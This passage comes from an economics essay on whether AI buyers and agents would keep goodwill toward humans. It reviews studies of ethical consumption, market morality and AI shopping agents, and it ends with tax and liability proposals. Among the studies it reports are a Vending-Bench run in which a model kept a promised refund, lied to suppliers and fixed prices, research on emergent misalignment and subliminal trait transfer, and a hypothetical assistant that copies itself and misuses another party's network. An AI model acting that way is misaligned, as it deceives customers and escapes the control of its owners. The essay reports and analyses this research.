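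*Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, by Hiscox and Smyth, describes a test with a less flattering result. A Michigan department store sold two identical groups of athletic socks and labelled one as made under good working conditions. At the same price, only 43% of customers chose the labelled socks, so many either didn't notice the label or didn't care. When the labelled socks cost more, about a quarter of customers bought them. In a 1999 poll, 76% of people had said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if they knew it didn't come from a sweatshop.

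Hiscox and Smyth ran a test in 2005 at an expensive home-furnishings store in Manhattan. They labelled one brand of candles and one brand of towels as made under fair conditions and left a similar rival brand of each unlabelled. Sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10% at the usual price, and by 16% to 33% when the store also raised their prices by 10% to 20%. Shoppers may have bought more at the higher price because they took it as a sign of quality, or as proof that the label meant something. The store was also known for supporting good causes, so its customers were hardly typical.

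The rival brands in that test had given the store the same assurances about their workers, so customers were rewarding the label rather than any known difference in how the brands treated people. This problem is common with ethical goods, because a shopper can't tell from the taste of coffee whether the farmer got a fair price.

### Animals people love and animals people eat

Unlike poor farmers, who can sell coffee, animals have no money and can't own property, so what they get depends on what people want from them. A dog can be well provided for if it lives with someone who has money and enjoys its company. The American Pet Products Association, a trade group, estimates that Americans spend roughly $150 billion a year on their pets. That is nearly as much as all the main donor countries gave in foreign aid in 2025. Environmental and animal charities together received $24.6 billion, according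 to Giving USA.

The same country slaughters more than nine billion chickens a year. Most of them grow up in crowded sheds and belong to breeds that reach full weight in about six weeks, which can leave them barely able to walk. Very few buyers wish chickens any harm, and many own a dog. But they want cheap chicken, and crowding and fast growth make it cheaper.

Shoppers can sometimes help animals. Teisl, Roe and Hicks, cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, found that canned tuna gained market share after the "dolphin-safe" label appeared in April 1990. But campaigners had already organised a tuna boycott, and Congress soon set rules for the label. It also helped that dolphins are popular and that protecting them didn't require anyone to give up tuna.

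Eggs are a clearer example of how much shoppers achieve by themselves. American shops had sold cage-free eggs at a higher price for years, but in the mid-2010s only about a tenth of the country's laying hens lived outside cages. By 2024 about 40% did. Much of that change began when campaigners pressed McDonald's, Walmart and other large companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, although several companies later missed or relaxed their deadlines. The rest came largely from state laws. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens and of some pork and veal. The European Union banned the smallest cages from 2012 but still allows larger ones.

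Californians who bought cheap eggs and then voted to require cage-free ones weren't necessarily hypocrites. A hen lays a dozen eggs in about two weeks, so a shopper who pays two dollars extra for a box gets one hen out of a cage for two weeks. If the measure passes, a voter pays the same extra two dollars, but so does everyone else, and millions of hens leave their cages. Likewise, if many machines would each pay a little to feed a village but none would pay the full cost, a common rule could help them feed it together.

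Even a good law covers only what voters notice and can afford. Cages were easy to photograph and cheap to give up, but a cage-free hen may still spend her life in a crowded shed. Higher-welfare chicken meat remains a small part of the American market. It comes from slower-growing birds, which cost more to feed, and it looks much the same as other chicken on a shelf.

### What happened to the horses

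There are so many chickens because they are useful to people, but horses lost most of their usefulness within a few decades. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and roughly a quarter of its cropland grew their feed. Then farmers bought tractors and cities bought trucks, and by 1960 only about three million were left. Some went to slaughter, often for pet food, but owners mostly just stopped breeding them, which didn't require anyone to dislike horses.

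The number of horses later recovered somewhat, to between six and seven million by recent estimates. People now keep them mainly for riding, racing and company. Many probably live better than a horse that pulled a coal wagon, but there are far fewer of them, and they depend on owners rich enough to keep a large animal for pleasure.

Horses are often cited as a warning for human workers, but their example is a better warning about population size than about treatment. Even then, owners decided how many foals were born, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. Chickens, like horses, can't bargain, but they are a worse precedent in one respect because they show that being useful doesn't guarantee decent treatment. Billions of them exist because people profit from them, and most live badly for the same reason.

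### Would machines be more generous than people?

Machines could be more ethical buyers than people are. Human sympathy evolved among small groups and is strongest for relatives, neighbours and animals with large eyes, but developers can at least try to choose what a machine cares about. Machines also learn from human writing, which contains much higher standards than most people live up to. A machine that acted on what people tell pollsters about sweatshops would shop far more ethically than the average customer in Michigan.

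Machines could also be much worse donors than humans. Human donors belong to the same species as the people they help and can imagine being hungry, while a machine might have no equivalent feeling. A machine that learns from human writing could pick up its excuses for neglect as well as its high ideals. The machine's designer may want it to make money, and a machine that gives generously still has to compete with rivals that don't. Machines might also lack some of the motives that sustain human aid, such as worry about migration or war.

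Humans would start from a far stronger position than any animal because they own nearly everything, write the laws and can explain what is being done to them. If they kept some of these advantages, they wouldn't have to rely on g alone. But donors are cutting aid to the poorest countries, whose people also have property, laws and governments and can describe their needs to donors who understand them.

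## Where would machine buyers' values come from?

Economists usually take preferences as given. An economist modeling the coffee market starts with customers who like coffee and works out what they will pay, without asking why they like it. This shortcut is fairly harmless when the buyers are people, because a coffee company can advertise to its customers but can't decide what they like. A machine buyer's preferences, however, depend partly on how its developer trained it, and the developer has a commercial reason to train it in whatever way customers will pay for. The machine goodwill share, g, therefore depends partly on customer demand for machines with goodwill toward humans.

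### How markets change what people want

The economist Samuel Bowles thinks it is a mistake to treat even people's preferences as fixed. His *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) lists five ways in which markets and other economic institutions can change what people want. People may see a choice differently when it comes as a purchase. Pay can change how much they enjoy doing something for its own sake. Markets affect who deals with whom and how much a good reputation is worth, and so which norms survive. Jobs teach habits and values that workers take home. Markets also influence how people learn their values, including how parents raise children and how schools teach them. Bowles admits that little of the evidence for these effects would convince a determined sceptic.

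For Bowles, a change in behaviour isn't enough to show a change in preferences. A waiter may smile because it earns him tips, but if he also becomes friendlier to strangers at the bus stop, where nobody tips him, the job has changed his preferences. The same test can help separate goodwill from obedience in a machine. An AI agent that treats customers well because its instructions tell it to is like the waiter smiling for tips. To learn more, someone has to change those instructions and see how the agent treats customers.

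People can carry lessons from one setting to another quickly. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, whom Bowles cites, had people work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The tasks changed their views on how to organise a work group, and even their abstract values about the individual and society, though nobody had mentioned those subjects.

Bowles also explains when businesses care about character. A shopper can see the fruit she is buying, so she doesn't need to know whether the grocer is a good man. An employer can't write a contract that specifies how hard someone will work in every situation, so the employee's work ethic affects profits, and a long-term employer has a reason and a chance to shape it. Firms that use AI agents have the same problem, since no instruction covers every case. They should be willing to pay for agents that are careful and honest on their behalf. But this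 only gives firms a reason to want agents that treat the firm well, and those agents may not be careful or honest with people outside the deal.

### Mice, leprosy patients and strangers

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested in 2013 whether markets make people less moral. Participants in Bonn could either take money or save a surplus laboratory mouse that would otherwise have died. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less. Other participants were sellers who each bargained with one buyer over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72% accepted, as did 76% of sellers in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

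In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk's explanation was that traders in a large market can tell themselves someone else will make the deal if they don't. This excuse is hard to answer because it is often true.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed another difference between the groups: the people deciding alone had decided once, while the traders had bargained for ten rounds. They therefore ran an experiment in Zurich that tested both deciding alone and trading, each for one round and for ten, with a leprosy patient in India in place of the mouse. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or their partner, but if they did, the experimenters didn't donate 60 francs for the patient's surgery. The table gives the share of people willing to take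 10 francs or less.

| Setting | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a significant difference, but the market did not. Part of the rise comes from the measure Bartling and colleagues took from Falk and Szech, the lowest price each person accepted in any round, because ten rounds give people ten chances to accept a low price. But when they used each person's median price instead, the share was still about 57% in both settings.

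Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. Of the other 57, 51 were willing to take 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 24 were willing to do so even in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that doing right in one round may have made people feel entitled to do wrong in another. An AI agent may not feel this entitlement, but it could make the same sort of purchase thousands of times, so one good decision in a test would be poor evidence of what its worst decision would be.

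Studies outside the laboratory mostly find a positive correlation between markets and fairness. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich et al. (2010) ran three games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ranging from Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who bought none of their food, to residents of Missouri, who bought all of it. In the simplest game, one player decided how to divide a day's local wage with an anonymous partner. In the other two, the partner or an onlooker could punish a stingy offer. Where people bought 20 percentage points more of their calories, offers were higher by about 2 to 3.4% of a day's wage. At that rate, offers would be 10 to 17% of a day's wage higher where people buy all their food than where they buy none.

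This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way if fair-minded communities find it easier to trade. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, found a similar pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. The folklore of groups that had money and traded with other communities gave more prominence to trust, helping others, and moral rules that apply to everyone. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* reports that, among 543 participants in 13 villages in Greenland, those more involved in the market behaved more morally toward anonymous people. It compares people within the same village, so differences between villages can't explain the result.

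*Markets and morality* (Chen and Reinhart, 2025) provides stronger evidence that markets can cause such changes. Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, workers who competed for pay in a tournament became more committed to moral rules, especially in their treatment of outsiders.

The experiments differ in who is affected by the choice, and this may matter as much as the market does. In Henrich's games, it affected a stranger the player might plausibly trade with one day. Henrich and his co-authors think norms of fairness spread partly because they made trade with strangers safer. The mouse and the leprosy patient had nothing to trade, and a bargain between two other people decided what happened to them. If machines developed market norms of their own, humans could benefit for as long as machines wanted to trade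 with them. A person with nothing to sell would, like the leprosy patient, be subject to bargains made by others.

### How a machine gets its dispositions

People acquire their values over many years from family, friends and work. A developer can train a new model in months, and different customers pay for different parts of the training.

Hadfield and Koh describe how a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. The developer pays for the computing but doesn't have to ask for the values, good or bad, because they come with the text. This may be the cheapest source of goodwill a machine will ever have. It could weaken as machines write more of the text that later models learn from.

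Developers then train the model toward a particular character. They can train it on people's ratings or train it to follow a written set of principles. Today this training helps attract human subscribers and firms that don't want a chatbot to embarrass them, but it might offer no benefit to a machine customer.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from people and $900 million from machine buyers that don't care how its model treats humans. Training the model to care about people costs $5 million, and the model then turns down harmful jobs for which machines would have paid $18 million. If people would leave without this training, the developer will still do it, because giving up $23 million is better than losing $100 million. The machine buyers then also get a model that cares about people.

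But if the developer can make a separate version for machines for $10 million, it recovers the $18 million and is $8 million better off. Human customers still pay for goodwill, but only in the version they use. Human demand can protect people who aren't customers as long as it is cheaper to build one model for everyone.

Developers also reward models for results, such as working code or completed sales. Firms that want the work done pay for this training, and machine customers would value it just as much. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to an incomplete contract. The developer can't list everything that matters, so a model may learn to pursue something the developer didn't intend. In *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, training models to sell made them more misleading, even though they were instructed to be truthful.

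Such training can change a model's behavior well beyond the task. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write computer code with security flaws. The model also began to give terrible advice on unrelated matters, and suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Breer and Locke's volunteers had likewise carried the effects of a narrow task into other parts of life. A developer that trained agents only to get the lowest price from suppliers could change how those agents treat everyone.

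Developers also train models on other models' answers, which cost less than human ones. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on those lists, it came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. Indifference to people might spread between related models in the same way, without anyone asking for it.

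The agent's owner adds the last layer of values by writing instructions, which costs almost nothing. A developer could spend millions on a model's character, and a shopkeeper could then tell the model in one sentence to maximise profit. How much goodwill is left depends on whether the model's character or the shopkeeper's instruction has more influence when they conflict.

Owners may also have a reason to avoid kind agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide. Two flexible agents split it equally, but a stubborn agent that insists on $70 can get it from a flexible one. Each owner would like to be the only one with a stubborn agent. If both choose one, the agents can't agree and nobody gets anything. An agent that cared about the other side would probably be flexible, so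 choosing it would often cost its owner money.

### What AI agents buy

Experiments on AI agents as shoppers are recent, and most used models that developers have since replaced. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour offers written by other models. Jan Kulveit, a co-author, also led *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers had GPT-4 reduce each of 109 human-written product advertisements to a list of facts, and five models wrote new advertisements from those lists. The same models, acting as shopping assistants, then chose between the human and AI advertisements for each product, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers ran similar tests with 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

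When GPT-4 had written the AI version, these were the shares of choices that went to it:

| Item | AI models choosing | Humans choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item. Still, the gap for products is so large that a few more judges would be unlikely to close it. The results are also dated, since the models included GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues worry that people will have to pay a "gate tax" for AI writing tools so that machine buyers treat them fairly.

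The models might have favoured their own kind or just liked the style. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that nothing in the experiment identified the writers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the original experiment to investigate this further. If models recognised and favoured their own writing, each should choose the advertisements it wrote more often than its general taste for AI text and the advertisements' appeal would predict.

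Models showed little preference for their own writing over another model's. They chose the AI-written product description 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across products, papers and films, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but could easily have missed one of two. An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues found that models preferred passages they had written, but Żatuchin notes that those passages also repeated what the models already believed.

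Żatuchin used no new models, so the reanalysis doesn't show whether current ones still have this preference. It does make the finding less sinister, because a woman selling hand-knitted jumpers could overcome such a buyer's preference by having almost any popular chatbot rewrite her advertisement. The experiment also doesn't measure whether models care about people, because each pair of advertisements described the same product and nobody's welfare depended on the choice.

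Models also tend to favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on what to study, which careers to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Because that might be good advice, the researchers also had the models estimate salaries. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although actual pay for the AI jobs in the matched pairs was less than 3% higher. An AI adviser with this bias could steer people's savings into data centres even if it had no goal of helping machines.

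A product's position on the page can also influence which one a machine shopper chooses. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents to choose something suitable for a typical person, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that if all eight products were identical, it would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%.

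These agents were good at following explicit instructions. The newer ones almost always chose the requested colour or brand and stayed within budget. Without such instructions, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive product about 9% of the time, even when an otherwise identical one was slightly cheaper.

Sellers could take advantage of the agents' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, even though the product was the same. In a market of such buyers, a firm might gain more by rewriting its description than by treating its customers better.

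Machine buyers might also reward speed more than quality. In 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with agents for businesses such as restaurants. Every model they tested had a strong bias toward the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Dishonest businesses could also trick some of the models into sending them every payment.

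All this matters only if agents buy things their owners don't want. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents and people did the same shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, and chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because Amazon sells so many similar products that two people would rarely match either. A more worrying result is that agents shopping for pleasure added something to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, even though they could decide not to buy. An economy dominated by such shoppers could have a lot of spending that nobody particularly wanted.

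### Agents with something to sell

A shopping agent mostly affects its owner and the sellers it turns down. An agent that runs a business has more chances to be kind or cruel, because it sets prices and deals with complaints.

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online. The shop lost money. Newer models did better in a second trial, but Anthropic thought many of their mistakes still came from being trained to be helpful, and compared the models to a friend who wants to be nice.

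Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, behaved very differently in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a year in the vending-machine business. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that it had made more money than any earlier model, partly by treating people badly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. It also lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and when several models ran competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

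The two trials used different models as well as different instructions, and only the office shop had real customers, so the instructions may not fully explain the cheating. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote as if it knew it was in a simulation, and keeping an imaginary customer's refund may not predict how a model would treat a real customer. Anthropic has since released several newer models. Vending-Bench does at least show that training toward a helpful character didn't stop a model from cheating when its instructions put profit above everything else.

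Helping customers can also be profitable. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a review of research on agents in markets, cites a study in which AI shopping assistants raised a seller's sales and reduced returns. Even a seller without any goodwill would want to provide such good service.

When both sides of a deal use agents, how well each person does may depend on how capable their agent is compared with the other side's. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, imagine two assistants that want to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way, and the other pays it for the concession. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such bargaining could increase inequality, since early evidence suggests that more capable assistants get better deals for their users.

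In Project Deal, a trading trial Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs with different models, people whose agents used the stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model generally didn't notice that they had done worse. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. A loyal agent may therefore be of limited use to someone who can't afford a strong model, and that person might never find out.

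### What models say they value

Researchers can also study models' values by asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues did this with many pairs of outcomes, then worked out how much value each outcome would need to have to explain the choices. This gives a kind of exchange rate. If a model were equally likely to choose saving one person from one group or ten from another, it would value the first person ten times as much as each of the others.

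By this method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. It also valued human lives differently depending on the country. Larger models gave answers that were more consistent with one another, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that the models had something like real values. These preferences would be alarming in a machine buyer with its own money.

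But GPT-4o is now an old model, and it gives up nothing when it chooses between hypothetical outcomes. A model could also answer consistently because it has read a great deal about how people answer such questions. Hadfield and Koh point to work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences. An exchange rate from a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model would spend money, much as people's promises to pollsters about sweatshop clothing were a poor guide to what they bought.

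### Goodwill or obedience?

By Bowles's test, some of the strongest preferences in these experiments are ones that nobody wanted. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore products' positions, the agents still favoured some positions, even when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Trained dispositions can therefore persist despite contrary instructions. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train durable goodwill, though nobody had deliberately trained the agents to prefer the top row.

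There is less evidence that kindness can last in the same way. Claudius was generous even though it was told to make a profit and its generosity cost money, as a shopkeeper with real goodwill might be. But the people who benefited were the ones asking for discounts, so it may just have been giving in to whoever was talking to it. An agent like that would be good to people only while they were the ones talking, and it might be just as accommodating if a supplier's agent asked it to keep quiet about a faulty heater.

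A better test would offer an agent a profitable deal that harmed someone outside the conversation who couldn't complain. Researchers could then vary the instructions, the cost of refusing and the signs that anyone was watching. They would repeat the choice many times, because a single sale could show little more than whether the agent had followed its instructions that day. If the agent kept refusing as the cost rose, without instructions to do so, that would be much better evidence of goodwill than any of the trials above.

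Even an agent that passed might not keep its values for long. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the agent's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. Market shares shifted too, although the products and the shoppers' instructions were the same. People seldom change their values so suddenly, and large numbers of them almost never do so at the same time. An update could change the values of millions of machine buyers in a day, and the developer would have little commercial reason to preserve the buyers' goodwill toward humans if its customers didn't want that goodwill.

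## Which institutions could keep the demand alive?

Governments could try to keep the demand alive by leaving more money with humans, which raises the human spending share, s. They could also make it profitable to treat people well whoever the customer is, or change the rules of the markets where machines trade. Nearly all of these proposals need somebody to enforce them after machines have become powerful.

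### Taxing machines

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* divides the tax problem into two stages. In the first, AI replaces workers, but people still do most of the consuming. Income tax revenue falls with wages just as more people need help, so governments would rely mainly on taxing consumption. In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources themselves, so taxing human consumption brings in too little. Such a tax can't raise s anyway, because it only moves money between people.

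In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) want AI taxes to distinguish final services from productive investment. A tax on AI tutoring affects only the family that buys it, while a tax on a drug laboratory's chips raises the cost of every drug the laboratory later develops. According to a summary titled *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they would instead put high taxes on the income from things in fixed supply, such as unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. Taxing land doesn't reduce its supply, and its owner can't move it abroad.

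For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing autonomous AI as a harvesting problem, and find that the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future. A standard fishery model shows why. As an invented example, suppose machines own K billion dollars of wealth, which grows by 0.2 × K × (1 − K / 1,000) billion dollars a year. The best long-run policy keeps that wealth at the level where one more dollar would add annual growth equal to people's discount rate, or 2 cents at a rate of 2%. At that rate, people leave the machines $450 billion and take $49.5 billion a year, or 11% of it. At 10%, they leave $250 billion and take $37.5 billion a year, which is a higher tax rate (15%) but less revenue.

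Unlike fish, however, taxpayers can move abroad and hire lawyers.

### Keeping humans at 20%

Suppose humans would decide 5% of all spending without a tax, and a government wants them to decide 20%. Out of every 100 dollars, machines would have 95, and the government has to move 15 of those to people. The tax rate on machine income is then 15 / 95, or 15.8%. In general:

**tax rate = (target share − s) ÷ (1 − s)**

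Here s is the share that humans would have without the tax. If it fell to 1%, the rate would rise to 19.2%, and if it fell to zero, the rate would be 20%. So the rate never has to exceed the target if the government can tax all machine income. If a third of that income escaped the tax, the rate on the rest would be 23.7% in the original case. These rates are not extraordinary, since the United States already taxes company profits at 21%.

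A single large gift would raise the human share of wealth only temporarily. In the earlier example, where humans consume 5% of their wealth a year and machines reinvest everything, a gift that raised the human share from 5% to 20% would be undone in about 31 years, when the share would be back at 5%. A yearly tax of 1% on machine wealth, paid to humans, would hold the share at 20%. Out of 100 units of wealth, humans would own 20, consume 1 and receive 0.8, while machines would own 80 and pay 0.8. Both would lose 1% of their wealth before investment returns, so their shares would stay the same. If machines also earned returns 15 percentage points higher than humans did, the tax would have to be 4%.

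These sums don't specify which humans get the money. An equal payment to everyone would give a laid-off bookkeeper some influence as a customer, but a subsidy to the owners of AI companies would raise s just as much. Machines would still spend four times as much as people, so people could struggle to compete for land and energy.

### Taking the tax in shares

Governments could also collect taxes in company shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of proposals, cites Bearer-Friend and Polcz's argument for equity taxes, which would give the public part ownership of companies that make generative AI. If a company gave the public new shares equal to 2% of the enlarged total every year, the public would own about 20% of the company after 11 years. Applying the tax to new companies as well as established ones would partly address Beren's worry that owners of old capital miss out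 on new kinds. But the public would get money to spend only when the companies paid dividends or somebody bought the shares.

The survey also covers sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and windfall clauses. A company that signs a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely, but the temptation to break the promise grows with the profits.

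Tax collectors also need to know whom to bill. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a digital "passport" that records what each autonomous system does, along with a ledger that divides the value of each task among labour, software, robots, data and capital. The company that benefits pays the tax, so the law doesn't have to treat the AI as a taxpayer. Dividing the value will often be arbitrary. If a crane needs both its operator and its software, removing either one loses the whole output, so either could be credited with all of it. The scheme also needs a company to bill, which it wouldn't have if an AI system owned itself.

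### Alaska's dividend

The best-known public dividend is Alaska's, which has paid most residents an equal amount every year since 1982, starting with $1,000. The money comes from the earnings of the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the fund. The legislature can spend the earnings but not the principal.

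The dividend became popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed letting the government use some of the fund's earnings. But Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, and oil prices fell sharply in 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the dividend annually, like other spending, regardless of the formula in the dividend law. Since 2018 the state has regularly used the fund's earnings to pay for government. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first but worth less than a third as much after inflation, although the fund had grown to more than $80 billion.

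Alaskans kept the fund but lost much of the dividend, even though nearly every adult who received it could vote. They also wanted schools and roads without an income tax. People without wages would probably defend a dividend much harder. But losing the vote would also hurt them more, and a government that didn't need taxpayers would have less reason to listen to them.

If people were given their own shares, the income wouldn't depend on a yearly budget, but people can sell shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash or didn't trust the vouchers.

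### What AI can own now

Governments could skip the tax if machines never owned anything, which is roughly the legal position today. Only legal persons can own property in their own name, and the law recognises humans and organisations such as companies as legal persons, but not AI systems.

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by law. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states and says Tennessee has also passed one, although The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026.

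The laws and bills differ in scope. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", so it covers the kind of status a company has. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood, and BeInCrypto reports that it would also stop them from owning property. Fox News reports that a Missouri bill would bar AI from owning property or holding corporate roles.

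Such laws would keep machines from becoming legal owners, but they wouldn't stop humans from letting machines make the decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American statutes, a person could set up a limited liability company that must follow a program's decisions, then leave the company with no humans in it. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. A company can also usually choose which state to register in, so one permissive state could undo much of the effect of other states' laws.

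The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for settling the question permanently while researchers are still studying whether AI systems could have moral status. If some AI systems did, a ban on ownership would protect human wealth by denying property to beings with interests of their own. A law that had to be renewed every ten years would give humans most of the same protection and let lawmakers consider new evidence.

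### Making care profitable

Raising s helps people as customers. Other rules could give machines a reason to treat people well even when the people have no money to spend.

Liability can keep up the demand for goodwill by making somebody pay for harm. Suppose an AI-run firm can save $300 by cheating a customer out of $1,000, and courts catch one cheat in ten. If the firm only has to repay the $1,000, cheating costs it $100 on average, so it still profits. Damages of $10,000 would raise the average cost to $1,000. But a firm with only $2,000 in assets can't pay more than that, so its average cost is $200 and it still gains by cheating. Liability therefore works much better if firms must carry insurance or hold enough assets to pay the damages they could owe.

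Hadfield and Koh consider registering every agent to a human or company that answers for everything the agent does. They point out that the law seldom holds people responsible for things they couldn't foresee or control, and owners increasingly give agents broad instructions such as "go make $1 million". As an alternative, they discuss letting people sue an agent in its own name and requiring it to hold assets that a court could seize. Regulators could also license agents for sensitive work in law or finance, much as they license human professionals.

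Records of past behaviour would let other traders avoid bad agents. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a single accidental breach of contract should put an agent on a blacklist forever. Agents might also erase or falsify their records.

Liability can't produce much generosity, though. In most legal systems, a rich person who doesn't feed a hungry stranger owes no damages. A machine could obey every law against harming people and still spend nothing on them, so the machine goodwill share, g, could stay at zero.

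Audits and certificates could reward firms that do more than avoid lawsuits, but much depends on who pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same arrangement would suit AI audits, although an AI system, unlike a smokestack, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

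Governments can also reward care through what they buy. In 1993 President Clinton ordered American federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers soon met the standard across much of the market, since that was easier than making separate machines for the government.

AI developers may profit from selling machines a separate, indifferent version of their model, as the developer in the earlier example did when it gained $8 million a year. A government could counter this by offering a contract that yields more than $8 million a year in profit, but only to developers whose every version meets a standard of care. This would also protect people who never deal with the government. But the contract would have to grow with the machine market, because a government that bought only 1% of what developers sold would have little influence.

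### Companies run by AI

Before courts can punish an AI system, they have to identify which one caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who asks an assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

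Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Every official action would need a secure digital certificate, which the human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then pass limited powers to other agents. A court could trace any certified action to the A-corp and its owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

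The certificate also gives the AI manager a reason to control its subordinates. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If the manager gave the certificate to an agent with different goals, that agent could spend the A-corp's assets or break the law in its name. Arbel and colleagues expect careless A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that act consistently and respond to fines.

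That would make it easier to enforce whatever duties the law already imposes. But the same competition would penalise an A-corp that voluntarily gave money to people. A-corps would also need new laws in places such as Delaware, where many American companies register and directors must be natural persons.

### Separate markets for agents

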